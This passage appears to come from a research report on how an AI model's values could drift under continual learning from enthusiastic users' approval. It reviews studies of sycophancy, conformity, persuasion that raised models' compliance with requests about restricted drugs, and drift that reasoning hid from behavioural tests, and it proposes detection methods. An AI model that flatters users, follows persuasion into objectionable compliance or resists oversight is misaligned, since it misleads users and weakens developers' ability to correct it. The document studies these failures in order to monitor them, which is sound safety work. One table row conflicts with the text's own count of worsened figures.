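|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
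| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Nine of the ten figures got worse, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The Llama model's disinformation fell on the same task.

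The experiment shows that approval alone can reward dishonesty nobody asked for. But El and Zou looked for harm only in the kinds of writing the models had trained on. A model that exaggerates in a sales pitch because exaggeration sells may still be accurate when somebody asks it to check a fact.

### Learning an outlook from reactions

The best evidence that a model can pick up the outlook behind what it says comes from psychiatry researchers. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set implied one belief about the self, such as "I am incapable" or "I am lovable", but almost never stated it.

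The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On parts that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes or explains events, the models chose the reply for the relevant belief 16.7% of the time before training and 31 to 41% of the time afterwards. Models trained on neutral reactions showed no such pattern.

The change also affected unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they were able to answer, models trained to react as if incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to react as if capable. The belief remained when the researchers gave the model another role. The change was not emergent misalignment, since at most 0.1% of the models' answers to the usual test questions for it were misaligned.

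The order of events resembles that in the UFO group, whose recruits acted like believers before they believed. The size of the shift also depended on whose reactions they were. In one model, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. This is a bad sign for the supplement example, because believers reward the assistant's own warm replies.

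However, these beliefs were about the self, not medicine, and all the reactions in each training set came from a single belief. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect. Live feedback is usually mixed, unless one group supplies most of it.

### Evidence that values resist change

Ordinary preference training often changes a model's opinions very little. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

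Fine-tuning changed the answers most, and it did so early. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model's answers became more supportive when it was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. Both shifts matched the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

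Preference training on two popular datasets then caused much less drift. Bhatia and colleagues call the further drift minimal, which slightly understates it, because support on climate change rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. They say the drift was small because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually differ in style, not opinion.

In one test, researchers built 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When training favoured support for immigration, direct preference optimisation raised the Llama model's support by 53 points, though the model already leaned that way. When training favoured opposition, the same method moved the model only partway. A method that uses a separate reward model and a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version hardly changed the model's position, though a weaker penalty allowed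 more drift.

The believers' ratings would look like those constructed pairs, because believers judge replies by their position on the supplement. The usual stability of preference training therefore offers little reassurance here. Using their favourite chats as fine-tuning examples wouldn't help either, because fine-tuning has the larger effect.

Google's models show a similar pattern. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with fine-tuning but no later training behaved much like the released models on safety tests. The team warns against applying this result to other companies' models, and a commenter suggests that Google's later safety training may simply be weak. By contrast, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that preference training was mostly responsible for suppressing unwanted traits in the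 models it studied.

Repeated training more closely resembles continual learning. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. With plain fine-tuning, traits including sycophancy mostly stayed level or faded. Training on documents the models had written amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials.

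The result changed when the researchers used direct preference optimisation and always preferred the latest model's replies to the original's. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the last model, but mostly did not when every cycle restarted from the original. The calculation for the supplement predicted the same difference between a moving and a fixed reference policy. This part of the experiment did not include sycophancy, and it assumed that users always prefer the newer replies.

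A well-trained character can also survive later harm to some extent. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate tests. When the 5% covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

They then trained the model on bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its scores on the two general alignment tests fell by only 0.08 and 0.07, compared with 0.36 and 0.46 for a model without the earlier training. The second model had been through no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found that rewarding general helpfulness in the same kinds of conversation brought no significant improvement.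 A user's thumbs-up is probably closer to a reward for helpfulness than to one for truthfulness, so approval can't be relied on to build good character.

Two other studies tested how well a model's character withstands pressure other than further training. In *Open Character Training* (2025), trained character held up better against hostile prompts than character set by instructions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught a model values from the start of pre-training, and those values largely survived changes to the model that destroyed its habit of refusing harmful requests. Neither result shows how well character would hold up after months of one-sided praise.

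### Three ways continual learning could change values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum essay, describes three routes by which an assistant's values might change after release.

The route with the most evidence is training in conditions that the developer does not choose. A company can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the assistant learns from whatever work people give it and whatever they reward. The essay compares this to the way people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. Composer's needless questions are a real example of behaviour shaped this way, and GPT-4o's flattery is probably another, but it is a prediction that such behaviour would become part of an assistant's values.

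Reflection may also change an assistant's values. An agent that reasons about its goals may reorganise them under a simpler principle, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to the utilitarian view that only total welfare matters. An assistant that keeps finding honesty and kindness in conflict when it talks to believers might decide that comfort comes first, and save that conclusion to memory. The essay supports this with arguments and human examples, not experiments, and acknowledges that other researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change. Howe and Carroll's models distorted written principles to fit the choices they had learned, which gives some reason to doubt that reflection would correct a drift toward agreement and suggests it might instead justify the drift.

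In the remaining route, values spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared updates. Parts of this already happen. Coding agents working on the same task can share a file of notes, and users have carried odd chatbot personas from one conversation to another by posting the prompts that produce them. The goblins passed between models through training data. The essay forecasts that values will spread more directly once many copies share one memory. According to the essay, the danger is greatest when agents' updates are unlimited and people can't read them, but companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public.

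### How far the evidence reaches

Of the three changes, saying what users want to hear is by far the best supported by evidence. It arises from ordinary ratings, spreads to new subjects and can probably outlast the feedback that produced it. There is much less evidence that users' approval makes an assistant favour those users' aims when they can't see the result. El and Zou's models, for instance, always wrote for the kind of audience that had rewarded them, so that study didn't test this.

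Wu and colleagues come closest to showing that a view can persist without the user, because their models' outlook affected their answers to factual questions that weren't tied to anyone in particular. Their result and the work on emergent misalignment make it quite plausible that narrow training can change a model's values. But in both cases researchers wrote or selected the training examples to carry a single message. None of these studies ran the experiment that is still needed, which is to train an assistant for many rounds on believers' ratings mixed with everyone else's, and then have a stranger ask it the questions about migraine and the knee brace.

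## How far do the findings about people apply to models?

Nobody has yet trained an assistant on believers' ratings for many rounds and then had an outsider question it, so part of the case for expecting value drift rests on the comparison with converts. That comparison could hold in two ways. A model might respond to friendship, praise and status much as people do. Or it might resemble a convert only in getting most of its input from one side, which would affect anything that learns from its input.

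| Finding about people | Nearest process in a model | Does it need feelings, needs or a life history? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts lose touch with people who would contradict them | Critics give few ratings or none | No | Transfers |
| They spend a great deal of time with members | One group supplies most of the feedback | No | Transfers, measured by share and not by hours |
| They grow fond of members | Approval makes similar replies more likely, and friendly text affects the next reply | Lasting affection does, reward doesn't | Transfers in part |
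| They earn status in the group | Training favours replies with high reward | Wanting status does, reward doesn't | Transfers in part |
| They act the part before they believe | Training on replies that express a view | Embarrassment and sunk costs do, learning from one's own output doesn't | Transfers in part |
| They leave, often by choice | Other users' feedback reverses the change, or the developer restores an old version | Deciding to leave does | Lacks evidence |

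### Hearing only one side

Losing contact with critics can change even a system that has no psychology. A program could store two answers about the migraine supplement, count the thumbs-up for each, and display the one with more. If believers supply 72% of the ratings, the program will display the answer that endorses the supplement. The system in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation also had no psychology, and one group ended up supplying nearly all of its data.

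In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% when they had a single ally, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted this experiment for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. It then chose between two words after reading that other "participants" had all picked the one it favoured less. Ten participants increased how often the models chose that word by 49 percentage points if they already used it some of the time. The increase was 30 points if they had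 not used the word before but it meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero if an unused word had a very different meaning. Results were similar with five participants.

People also tend to move to outlooks near their own. In five of the ten groups that Greil and Rudy compared, members had adopted a variation on what they already believed, which the sociologist Richard Travisano calls "alternation" rather than conversion. A consensus might therefore move an assistant from "the evidence does not support this" to "some people report relief", but not straight to "this cures migraine". *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models with twelve health claims and found that they differed considerably in how easily conflicting evidence persuaded them, but that clearly false claims persuaded almost none. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could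 take a model further. They didn't test this, but repeated updates with a moving reference policy would produce such a series.

Hu and Qu (2026) found in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* that a repeated wrong answer can sway models even when it has no speaker, which is a good reason not to call these shifts peer pressure. They took questions that six small open models had answered correctly, showed the models a wrong answer six times, and asked again. The models gave up the correct answer in 66.5% of cases when the wrong answer had no speaker, 57.4% when it came with labels such as "Person 1", and 79.4% when it was attributed to a panel of expert professors. When the models were only asked to double-check, they gave up 10.3% of their correct answers.

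Most of the effect therefore came from repeated text, and claimed expertise added a moderate amount. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou always attributed repeated words to participants, so their study can't show whether the newer models were responding to other people's choices or just to a word that appeared several times. The distinction hardly matters for a continually learning assistant, because one-sided text is enough to produce the effect.

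Models can also overreact to a contrary opinion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about the latitude of cities, then gave them advice supposedly from another model of known accuracy. When the advice contradicted its answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the laws of probability justified. It adjusted by about the right amount when the advice agreed.

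Losing critics harms a model much as it harms a person, but getting one back helps the model less. Within a conversation, a lone critic could protect an assistant as an ally protected Asch's participants, but in training the critic's rating is only one more rating. If fifty comparisons favour endorsing the supplement and one favours the correction, the reward gap is 3.9 units. Beta multiplies the reward in the formula for the trained policy, so with beta at 0.5, one update multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5 × 3.9), or about 7. This raises the endorsement rate from 30% to 75%.

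### Time spent with the group

Sociologists agree most on intensive interaction as a condition for conversion, and the nearest equivalent for an assistant with frozen weights is a long conversation. When Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated views mostly in the early rounds. Their actions, such as which tool they picked for a task, changed more as the conversation went on. Lofland and Stark's verbal converts also professed the belief first and acted on it only after close daily contact.

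The resemblance may be a coincidence. Converts held back from acting on their belief because they would have lost money, time and perhaps a career, whereas a model loses nothing by choosing a different tool.

For an assistant whose weights change, the relevant measure is the believers' share of the feedback, not their hours of contact. Hours matter for people because their time is limited. A Daytop resident who spent every evening with other residents had no evenings left for old friends. An assistant can talk to believers and everyone else at the same time, so chats with believers don't crowd out anyone else's. If we measure share of feedback instead, the finding applies to models quite directly, because a model trained mostly on one group's reactions learns mostly what that group likes.

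### Praise and friendship

A believer's praise can reach an assistant as a rating or as text in a conversation. A rating is turned into a number, and training then makes similar replies more likely. The same number from an automatic grader would have the same effect. When the praise is text in a conversation, the model reads it before writing its next reply, so the wording might matter.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the second route in 28,000 conversations that asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Half the prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion, including authority, shared identity and liking (in this study, praise). The model complied 72.0% of the time with persuasion and 33.3% without it. Praise raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%. It made no difference to the drug request,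 because the model already complied 99.9% of the time with the version without praise.

The study has a weakness in its controls. All seven control prompts for the drug request were supposed to contain no persuasion, yet the model's compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the prompt. Incidental wording evidently affected the model at least as much as praise did.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), the team repeated the work with newer models that reason before they answer, using 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash about six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Praise raised it only from 19% to 26%, and a model's reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". Shared identity raised it more, from 23% to 45%. Identity matters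 to people as well. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a 1990 study in which public conformity was 58% when the pressure came from the participants' own group and 8% when it came from another.

These experiments measured only whether a model would break a rule in its next reply, not whether it adopted the other person's outlook, and nothing it did carried over to the next conversation. Still, they show that friendly words can have some effect apart from any reward.

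Warm messages might make a model more likely to agree even if it feels nothing, and research at Anthropic points to a possible mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotion words such as "loving" and "hostile". Strengthening these directions changed the model's stated preferences among activities, and directions of this kind also affected how sycophantic it was. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about the research, suppressing the positive directions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

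But they found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The model can look back at friendly text earlier in the conversation, and stored notes could carry some of it into the next one. So far there is no evidence that a model has anything like a convert's affection for a friend, which lasts between meetings and makes that friend more believable on every subject.

### Rewards and rank

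The therapeutic communities that Rudy and Greil describe gave privileges to residents who said and did the right things, and some gave every resident a rank. Training on approval similarly rewards a model for replies that conform to the judges' standards. Both kinds of reward can produce conforming behaviour before anyone knows whether there is conviction behind it.

The resemblance between people and models ends once the reward has been given. A resident who had become a manager had something to lose, but a model doesn't keep its reward after an update, so it can't lose that reward by changing its answers. Sunk costs and side bets therefore have no known counterpart in models.

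Promotion among people has a counterpart in models. If a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one that users like best, the most flattering version may be the one everybody gets, even if it has no ambition to be chosen.

### Acting before believing

Greil and Rudy cite a suggestion that members of Hare Krishna could become committed to taking part long before they really understood or accepted its teaching. The nearest process in a model is training on its own replies. Several experiments have tested a milder version, in which a model writes something and then gives its opinion.

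In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rate him, with instructions to ignore the essay and use its general knowledge. They either ordered it to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Its ratings shifted toward the view it had argued. Ratings after essays for and against Putin differed by 3.2 standard deviations when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and by 4.2 when it had supposedly chosen, both enormous differences by the standards of research on people.

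Psychologists have long attributed such shifts in people to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views, which should be greater when the act is voluntary. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had something that functions like a self, though they did not claim it was conscious. They conceded that part of the shift could occur simply because a model that has just produced positive text tends to produce more of it.

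Cummins and colleagues think this simpler cause is enough. They report in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote them. Lehr's team answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidate this claim.

The evidence about people has also become weaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Writing an essay against their own views changed participants' attitudes, but choosing freely to write it made no difference. GPT-4o thus showed an effect of free choice that textbooks attribute to people but that a large test on people failed to find. Perhaps it had learned from its training text how people are supposed to behave, in which case it would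 reproduce the theory's predictions but be a poor model of how people actually change their minds.

Other evidence is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when they told it that the visible answer came from another model, so authorship does seem to matter in some tasks. In Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, compliance with a request rose from 47% to 83% when the model had first granted a milder one.

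On the other hand, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put simulated people through three classic experiments on attitude change and found that they changed their attitudes only when a psychological theory was built into how they made decisions. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models given a self-contradictory identity could prefer to keep it even when offered a coherent one, whereas models with a strong general drive for consistency would be expected to switch. The tendency to keep the contradictory identity was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

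Nearly all of this happened within single conversations, while the models' weights were frozen. Wu and colleagues' training experiment is closer to what a continually learning assistant would go through. In that experiment, the model's outlook shifted most when the reactions came as its own replies, so a model can come to hold a view after repeatedly expressing it. Balch's UFO recruits had given away their possessions and would have been humiliated to go home, but nobody has shown that a model needs comparable pressure for this to happen.

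### Leaving and being restored

People leave groups because they fall out with a leader, meet outsiders, or gradually stop believing. An assistant can't leave its users, and the nearest equivalent is a change in the feedback it receives. There is very little evidence on whether ordinary feedback from other people would undo a shift in an assistant's values. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model quickly reversed its behavior when its user's preference reversed, but that preference concerned writing style.

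A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, which removes all effects of the later training. People have no equivalent option, since a former member of a group still lives with the memories, the lost years and often the damaged friendships. Going back still has drawbacks for the developer, who loses other improvements and may annoy users who liked the new version. One could adapt Zablocki's bribe test by asking how much revenue a company would give up to restore a version that its most enthusiastic users like less.

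### Arguments against the comparison

The sociologists' most important finding may be that people want company. Galanter's joiners needed it more than those who went home, and a person with few friends has a reason to value a group that offers some. Nobody has shown that a model needs to belong. This alone doesn't prove that the processes differ. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to critics who call models "just" next-token predictors without saying which essential capacity they lack. But the need to belong is a specific capacity, and it is up to those who rely on the comparison to show that a model has it.

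An assistant in training doesn't choose which users it learns from, whereas people approached by religious groups compare groups, bargain and mostly say no. The assistant fits the passive convert of Lofland and Stark's theory better than most actual converts did, which is a reason to be careful about applying findings on how people search for and choose a group.

Models can also learn from far more people at once. A convert meets perhaps a few dozen members, while a single update can combine the reactions of millions of users. If those reactions are varied and the developer weights them sensibly, the update can reflect the views of more dissenters than a person meets in a lifetime. This doesn't hold if only a few users give ratings.

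The largest difference is that a developer, who is outside the relationship between an assistant and its users, has nearly complete power over the assistant, and nobody in a convert's life has such power over the convert. A convert's parents can argue and plead, but a developer can copy the assistant, train one copy without the believers' ratings, compare the two, examine the internals of both and delete either.

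Whether a developer's oversight protects the assistant depends on the developer's judgment. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, but the company put users' approval first. Enthusiastic users can win over a company that judges its assistant by how much people like it, just as they can win over the model.

### What weak evidence about people implies

In Barker's study, nine in ten people who signed up for the Unification Church's workshops never joined, despite days of attention and compliments. This result doesn't support the claim that a few warm enthusiasts will inevitably win over an assistant.

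We can't use the human drop-out rates to predict whether assistants will drift often or rarely. Most of the people in those studies resisted by going home, whereas an assistant goes through every update. The few who joined were also unusual, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened to the rest if they had been made to stay. The training experiments on models are much better evidence of how often assistants will drift.

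The finding that converts' accounts are unreliable applies more directly to models. People whose outlook has changed sincerely describe their past in terms of the new outlook. Training changes the same weights that produce a model's reports about itself, so an assistant that has come to favour the supplement might explain that it has simply looked at the evidence more carefully. Hu and Qu found that when a model switched to a repeated wrong answer, its explanation rarely mentioned the repetition. Asking an assistant whether its users have influenced it is therefore a poor test. A developer can instead ask both the assistant and its original release about the supplement and compare the answers. Researchers who study converts seldom have a record of what the person believed beforehand.

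### Experiments that would test the parallel

The most useful experiment would keep the total reward fixed and vary who gives it. Suppose several copies of an assistant each receive 1,000 approvals for the same replies endorsing the supplement. One copy gets its approvals from fifty regular users who return under recognisable names and chat warmly, another from 1,000 people who each appear once, and a third from an automatic grader.

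If the training data contain only replies and scores, all three copies will receive identical updates and turn out the same. The model must be able to see who is giving the approval, for example in stored notes. The two copies with human users must also see the same friendly wording, with only the names rearranged, or any difference between them could come from the text. After training, strangers would ask all three copies about migraine. If the copy with regular users endorsed the supplement to strangers more often than the others did, something like a bond would be affecting its answers. If it did so only with its fifty regular users, it would merely have learned to recognise them, as Williams and colleagues' models recognised gameable users.

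Four other experiments would test particular findings in the same way.

| Finding about people | Keep the same | Vary | Result that would support a close parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally greatly reduces conformity | The believers' ratings | Whether critics supply no ratings, one or many | The first critic's rating reduces drift far more than the formula predicts |
| Friends make a message more credible | The claim and its wording | Whether the speaker is an old friend from chats about other subjects, a stranger or nobody | The model accepts the claim most often from the friend |
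| Acting the part leads to belief | The text endorsing the supplement | Whether training presents it as the model's own reply or as somebody else's | The model's answers to strangers change more after training on its own replies |
| Commitment grows with time | The current endorsement rate and the corrective feedback | Whether the model reached that rate in one update or in fifty | The model that drifted for longer takes more feedback to correct |

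Researchers could run all of these experiments on small open models with simulated users. The last one deserves priority because its result would matter even to developers who have no interest in converts. If fifty small updates are harder to reverse than one large one, it is a mistake to wait and see whether drift corrects itself.

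## What would show drift early?

User approval, which developers already track, is a poor way to detect drift. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a test that applied repeated pressure to give a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was 81.9% accurate, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the version told to agree at almost any cost 8.7%. About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the ordinary and most sycophantic versions about equally. They had little chance to notice mistakes because they weren't asking the questions used to measure accuracy, but a believer asking about the migraine supplement is in much the same position.

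Users rate conversations lower when they notice harm. In the rated Claude conversations that *Who's in Charge?* examined, approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgments in ways they often regretted, but above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer therefore also needs a fixed, representative outside panel whose judgments it gathers separately from ordinary feedback.

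### Seven signs and how to measure them

Each sign in the table has a parallel in the research on converts, which suggests where to look but isn't evidence about models. The evidence from models is uneven. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked how far small models moved from their starting point during training. Work on the loss of critics is limited to simulations and arguments. For example, Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, suggests without data that satisfaction can rise as drift deepens, because some dissatisfied users leave and the rest keep the loop going.

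| Sign | Observation about people | What to measure | Evidence | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few users supply most feedback | Converts spend much of their time with committed members | Share of ratings from the most active users and from groups that rate alike | Simulated users changed a model for everyone; untested as an alarm | A team of experts submits many ratings at once |
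| User ratings and the panel's move apart | Members praise a newcomer while relatives worry | Difference between the two ratings of the same replies, for each version | Naveed and Fain found that approval didn't track accuracy; untested over time | The panel doesn't share the users' needs |
| Critics leave | People with weaker outside ties were likelier to join | Share of users who once objected and remain active, compared with other users | Simulations, and Yao's argument | The price rises or a rival appears |
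| The assistant corrects fewer false claims | Members stop voicing doubts | Share of a fixed list of false claims that it corrects | Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an automatic grader agreed with people about 92% of the time | The grader mistakes a gentle correction for agreement |
| Answers change with the user's profile | Members admit doubts in private but not at meetings | Profile-swap test | Fitting profiles increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested | The profile matters to the answer, as when a user takes another medicine |
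| A group's vocabulary reaches other users | Recruits quickly pick up the jargon | Frequency of the group's words in replies to everyone else | OpenAI traced its models' goblins this way | The words become popular everywhere |
| The model moves away from the original | Converts describe their past in terms of their new outlook, so only an earlier record can show the change | Differences from the original release in answers and internal activity | Nghiem and colleagues missed 1.8% of harmful checkpoints | Harmless training also moves a model |

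The developer has to measure how much of the feedback comes from groups as well as from individuals. When fifty believers supply 72% of the ratings, each supplies less than 1.5% on average, so a list of the most active raters would look normal. To find such a group, the developer has to look for users who praise the same kinds of reply, which requires an anonymous label linking each person's ratings.

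### Why averages mislead

Suppose an assistant learns to flatter 2% of its users, who send 2% of the messages, and 80% of its replies to them turn harmful. The overall rate of harmful replies rises by only 1.6 percentage points (0.02 × 0.80).

When harmful replies increase only within a small group of users, ordinary mistakes make the rise hard to detect in the overall rate. If 3% of replies to every group were harmful before the change, the overall rate would rise to about 4.5%. A developer would have to check about 2,400 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Within the affected group, ten replies from each version would probably be enough, because about eight of the new version's replies would be harmful and probably none of the old version's.

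The developer should sample equal numbers of conversations from different kinds of user, including people who never rate anything, and report each group separately. But the developer may not know which groups matter. Williams and colleagues found that a model could use something as arbitrary as a favourite colour to recognise the users who rewarded harmful replies. To look for groups it hadn't thought of, the developer could run the old and new versions of the model on the same real conversations, sort the conversations by how much the reply changed, and check what the most affected users have in common.

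The test conversations should include some that the assistant trained on, because standard benchmarks can miss targeted harm, as they did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Only the company has the training conversations, so outside evaluators need its help to run this check. An AI judge can read some of the replies, but it may miss subtle steering, as the filter in those experiments did. People should therefore read the replies that changed most.

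Averaging over questions can hide drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, although the model had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. An assistant that had drifted only on migraine questions could likewise keep a good overall score for health advice.

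### Running the profile-swap test

In a profile-swap test, an assistant gets the same question several times, and only what it has been told about the user changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this test with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. When models saw a short profile that fitted the message, they wrongly agreed 6.97 percentage points more often than with no profile. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and after a long, unrelated conversation about science, mathematics and coding, the models wrongly agreed 1.45 points less often. The increase from a fitting profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

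None of these models was learning from its users during the test, so the results measure how easily a profile sways a model and are not evidence of drift. To detect drift, a developer has to test the original release as well. For the supplement, the test could run as follows:

1. Write about thirty questions on whether the supplement prevents migraine, each in several wordings.
2. Prepare a profile of a believer, a profile of a sceptic and one of an unrelated person, such as a keen gardener, all of the same length. Add a condition with no profile and one with a long conversation about something else.
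3. Put every question to the original release and the current version under each condition, several times, with learning switched off.
4. Have graders who can't see the profile or the version mark whether each reply endorses the supplement. The tone may vary with the user, but the verdict on the evidence should not.

Testing with the sceptic's profile shows whether the assistant follows whatever preference it finds. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the stated preference reversed 94.8% of sycophantic answers. They also tested profiles and retrieved memories separately and together, which would help a developer find out which was responsible.

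The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Original release endorses | Current version endorses |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 30% | 28% |
| Believer | 37% | 65% |
| Sceptic | 24% | 9% |
| Gardener | 30% | 29% |
| Long unrelated conversation | 29% | 28% |

The believer's profile raised endorsement by 7 points in the original version and by 37 in the current one, so 30 points of the current gap appeared after release. If the gap were 7 points in both versions, the assistant would be swayed by profiles but would not have drifted toward believers in particular. If every figure in the right-hand column had risen by 30 points, the assistant would have drifted with all users, and swapping profiles in the current version alone would not have revealed that drift.

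The test profile has to resemble what the assistant would see in real use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile's effect fell from 6.97 to 3.87 points when a long unrelated conversation separated it from the question, so the test should put the profile where the product puts it. Invented profiles may also lack the cue the model has learned to respond to, so profiles from real believers, used with permission, would make a better test. Some questions should also be in believers' own words, because an assistant may recognise a believer by phrasing alone.

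### Monitoring the model's internal activity

A developer can also check for change inside the model, which takes less work than grading thousands of replies. Nghiem and colleagues did this every ten steps while they fine-tuned four small models on harmful or harmless material. They ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged its internal activity, and measured how far the average had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They used these seven measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm when the predicted rate passed 6%.

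On unseen training material, the monitor missed only 4 of 217 harmful checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones, all in training runs that later turned harmful. But the monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 harmful runs, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

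The direction of movement matters as well as the distance. A monitor that used only the overall distance from the original model missed 24% of the harmful checkpoints. When the researchers trained models on safe advice about extreme sports, two of them moved 72% and 65% as far as copies trained on dangerous advice, yet hardly ever gave misaligned answers. Using the same team's code, Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice moved the reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. This is another reason to compare the assistant with a copy trained on feedback from people who have no view on the supplement.

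Some distance measures also react to changes in a model sooner than others. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) added growing amounts of random noise to 26 models that turn sentences into numbers. Its own measure reacted first in 73% of them, and a common alternative was never first. But random noise is very different from feedback that pushes a model in one direction, so the ranking might not hold for drift.

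A model can also deteriorate without changing much. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that as systems learn repeatedly, their predictions become less varied and they change less internally, while the usual accuracy scores hold steady or improve. An alarm that responds only to large changes would miss this, so it makes sense to also track how much the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions vary.

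A monitor calibrated on one model may fail on another. Nghiem and colleagues' main monitor missed every harmful checkpoint when moved to a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after they recalibrated it for that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. This is a serious problem for a continually learning assistant, because each update starts from a model that earlier updates may already have misaligned. The developer should calibrate the monitor on the original release and keep measuring later versions against that release.

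### Drift that reasoning hides

Many assistants now reason before they answer, which can hide a change from behavioural tests. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then tested whether it would turn down resources or access it didn't need. With reasoning on, it gave the right answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. The gap was 30.4 points when reasoning was off. The model's internal readings had also moved most of the way toward those of a model trained entirely on harmful advice.

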